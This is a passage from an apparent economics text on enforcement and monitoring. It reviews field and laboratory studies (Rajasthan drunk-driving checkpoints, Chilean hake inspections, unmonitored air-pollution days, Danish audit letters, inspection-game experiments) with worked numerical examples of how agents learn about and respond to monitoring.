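The fixed-q model describes these agents better, because on average they reacted to the sanction as if monitoring stayed the same. An analyst who relied on it would still misjudge what enforcement achieves. Suppose agents in the running example believe that q is 0.20. The penalty rises from 40 to 45, and the observer raises the true q from 0.20 to 0.30. Agents think a violation is worth 10 − 9 = +1, so they continue to violate, although it is actually worth 10 − 13.5 = −3.5. The extra monitoring catches more violations, but it doesn't deter agents until they find out about it.

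Friehe and colleagues conclude that governments that raise penalties may also need to tell people how intensively they monitor, and that heavier penalties alone may do little where monitoring is hard to see. Their data support the first point better than the second, since agents took the donation much less often under heavier sanctions even though their estimates of q did not change.

### Agents who learn where the observer looks

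In most field experiments on enforcement, the researchers set the amount of monitoring. These studies can show how agents respond to different patterns of monitoring, but not how an observer would respond to a heavier penalty.

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a campaign against drunk driving that the researchers worked on with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Before the campaign there was almost no enforcement. In a comparison group of stations, surveyors saw police checkpoints on 7 of 925 nights. In the main round of the campaign, 123 of 183 stations set up checkpoints, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*.

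The head of each station ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint at the best place, while others rotated them at random among the three. The number of checkpoints varied from one to three a week in both groups, so the stations that rotated spread the same effort over three places instead of one.

Rotating checkpoints reduced nighttime accidents by 35 percent and nighttime deaths by 36 percent during the campaign and the 90 days after it, although the estimate for deaths is less certain. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The abstract gives smaller reductions for rotating checkpoints, 17 percent for accidents and 25 percent for deaths, but in the results section these are the averages for all stations with checkpoints.

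The comparison gives another reason to include every act open to the agent. In the running example, a q of 0.25 on one road deters violations if that is the only road. But if the agent can also take an unmonitored road where a violation gains 9 instead of 10, it takes that road and violates there. The average monitoring rate on the first road is then a poor measure of the risk the agent faces.

However, drivers did not just move to the next road. In the week after the campaign, police held one more checkpoint on the second-best road in each area. In areas where checkpoints had rotated, they found 63 percent fewer drunk drivers than in the comparison group, and in areas where all earlier checkpoints had been on the best road, they found 32 percent fewer. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met a checkpoint on one road concluded that others were risky too. Only about 60 percent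 of stations held this last checkpoint, and the effect that fixed checkpoints had on the second-best road lasted only 39 days.

The researchers explain this behaviour with a bandit model, named after the slot machine, in which a person learns about an option only by trying it. A driver finds out whether police are on a road that night only by taking it, so one who stays at home learns nothing. By their estimates, drivers started with such vague beliefs about which road was best that they learned quickly once they met a checkpoint.

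The best campaign in the model depends on these initial beliefs. With drivers' actual beliefs, a campaign of 100 days works best, because police have to convince drivers that they are watching even the roads where drivers least expect them. If drivers had known how long and how intensive the campaign would be, 20 days would have been enough, with 90 percent of checkpoints on the preferred road. A modeller who gave both groups the same known q would miss this difference.

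Among police stations that used fixed checkpoint sites, those with more frequent checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers each night. Accidents did not fall significantly, so many drunk drivers had probably found another route. From arrest figures alone, the police could have wrongly concluded that the checkpoints were deterring drunk driving.

### Fish sellers and unmonitored days

Agents can also learn when the observer checks and what the observer misses. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment that randomly varied how often and how predictably the government inspected vendors at different street markets. To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent surveyors to pose as shoppers and try to buy hake.

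Predictable visits became less effective over time as vendors moved their sales to other days and markets. More surprisingly, frequent visits worked less well than infrequent ones. Vendors who saw more inspections learned more ways to evade them. Many stopped displaying hake but would still sell it from out of sight.

In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, a vendor can sell openly, sell while hiding the fish, or not sell at all. Hiding costs something, and it works better the more inspections the vendor has seen. Suppose that hiding costs 3 in the running example and that the vendor expects an inspection with probability 0.30. Selling openly is worth 10 − 12 = −2. If hiding prevents a fine in only 20 percent of inspections, selling hidden fish is worth 7 − 0.8 × 12 = −2.6, so the vendor complies. Once the vendor has learned to avoid a fine in half of inspections, selling hidden fish is worth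 7 − 0.5 × 12 = 1, so the vendor sells.

The earlier concealment model assumed that agents already knew how well hiding worked. The Chilean study suggests that they learn this from inspections, so monitoring today can make monitoring less effective later. More frequent inspections raise q but also let agents learn faster. The study also compared inspections with a campaign that asked consumers not to buy hake in September. In the first version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) estimated that the campaign achieved two thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme. Vendors could not defeat the campaign by learning an inspector's habits, and the government later expanded it.

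Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak describe a study of a similar problem in Ecuador, where the tax authority obtained better information about firms' revenues. Firms then reported higher costs as well, so their total tax payments did not change. A model that included only the better information about revenues would have predicted higher tax payments.

Monitoring can be predictable because it follows a public schedule. Eric Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied American air-quality monitors that measured particle pollution only once every six days. Using satellite data for the same areas, Zou found that pollution was about 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. The gap was largest when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped reduce pollution on those days.

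As with the ticket inspector who comes every fourth day, the average monitoring rate is of little use here, because a polluter could look up which days were unmonitored. The difference is small, which also shows that much pollution does not respond to monitoring from one day to the next, perhaps because many sources are hard to turn off for a day.

### Telling taxpayers about the audit

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers in which the Danish tax authority announced audit probabilities, as a committed observer does in theory. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of the taxpayers and did not audit the other half. The next year it wrote to randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50 percent chance of an audit.

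The first audits found almost no evasion on income reported by employers, banks or other third parties, but substantial evasion on income that taxpayers reported themselves. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income, and neither affected income reported by third parties. This supports a model where the probability of detection depends on the act, since an announced audit adds much more risk for income that only the taxpayer knows about.

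The experiment also shows that people respond to information about q, which helps interpret Friehe and colleagues' flat estimates. Agents may not infer more monitoring from a heavier penalty, but they can respond when an authority tells them about the monitoring itself. But a letter announcing a 50 percent chance of an audit is far more specific than most real enforcement, and the experiment tests responses to announced monitoring more than the beliefs people form on their own.

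### Equilibrium play or slow learning

Researchers who find behaviour close to an equilibrium cannot conclude that people reasoned their way to it. Without the random element, Rauhut and Junker's simulated players averaged the equilibrium rates of theft and inspection, although they had no information about their opponents' payoffs and reacted only to the past. The rates rose and fell in cycles, so reporting only the averages would have hidden how the players reached them.

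People whose behaviour is far from equilibrium may still reach it eventually. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, compared 196 laboratory participants with a learning rule called fictitious play, in which a player best responds to the frequencies seen so far, and found that people learned slowly. Slow learning can look like deterrence. Suppose a potential thief has seen 12 inspections in 15 rounds under a light fine, then 1 in 5 rounds under a heavy fine. Averaging all 20 rounds gives an estimated inspection rate of 65 percent, although the recent rate is only 20 percent. The thief then stops stealing because of inspections made under the old fine.

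The order of the fines in Rauhut and Junker's experiment allows a rough check, because participants had no experience of the other fine in the first half of each session. The table uses the midpoints of the ranges given earlier.

| | Light fine | Heavy fine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, first half | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Theft, second half | 68% | 40% | 28 points |
| Inspections, first half | 52% | 49% | 3 points |
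| Inspections, second half | 59% | 36% | 23 points |

The heavier fine was associated with less theft even in the first half, so memories of an earlier fine cannot explain the whole effect. But the difference was more than twice as large in the second half, when such memories could matter. Inspectors hardly responded to the size of the fine at first but clearly did later, which moved their behaviour towards the equilibrium prediction, while theft moved away from it. Participants may also have reacted to the change in the fine itself, and fifteen rounds are too few to show whether theft would eventually have returned to 50 percent.

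Researchers who fix the monitoring in a field study for a few months learn how agents adapt, but not whether the observer would have kept monitoring. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak mention an Indian scheme to penalise nurses who did not come to work. It was effective at first, but health officials undermined it, and within 18 months it had no effect. A six-month evaluation could have supported a model with fixed monitoring, while a two-year one would have shown that the model had to include the observer's behaviour.

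To test payoff irrelevance in the field, researchers would need to raise the penalty in some randomly chosen districts, let the local police decide how much to monitor, and track both violations and patrols for several years. They would also need a measure of violations that does not depend on the police, such as the Chilean surveyors' data or the American satellite data. If violations fell soon after the change and rose again as patrols became rarer, that would support Tsebelis's account. If violations stayed lower while patrols settled at a lower level, the continuous game or a model with noisy choices would fit better.
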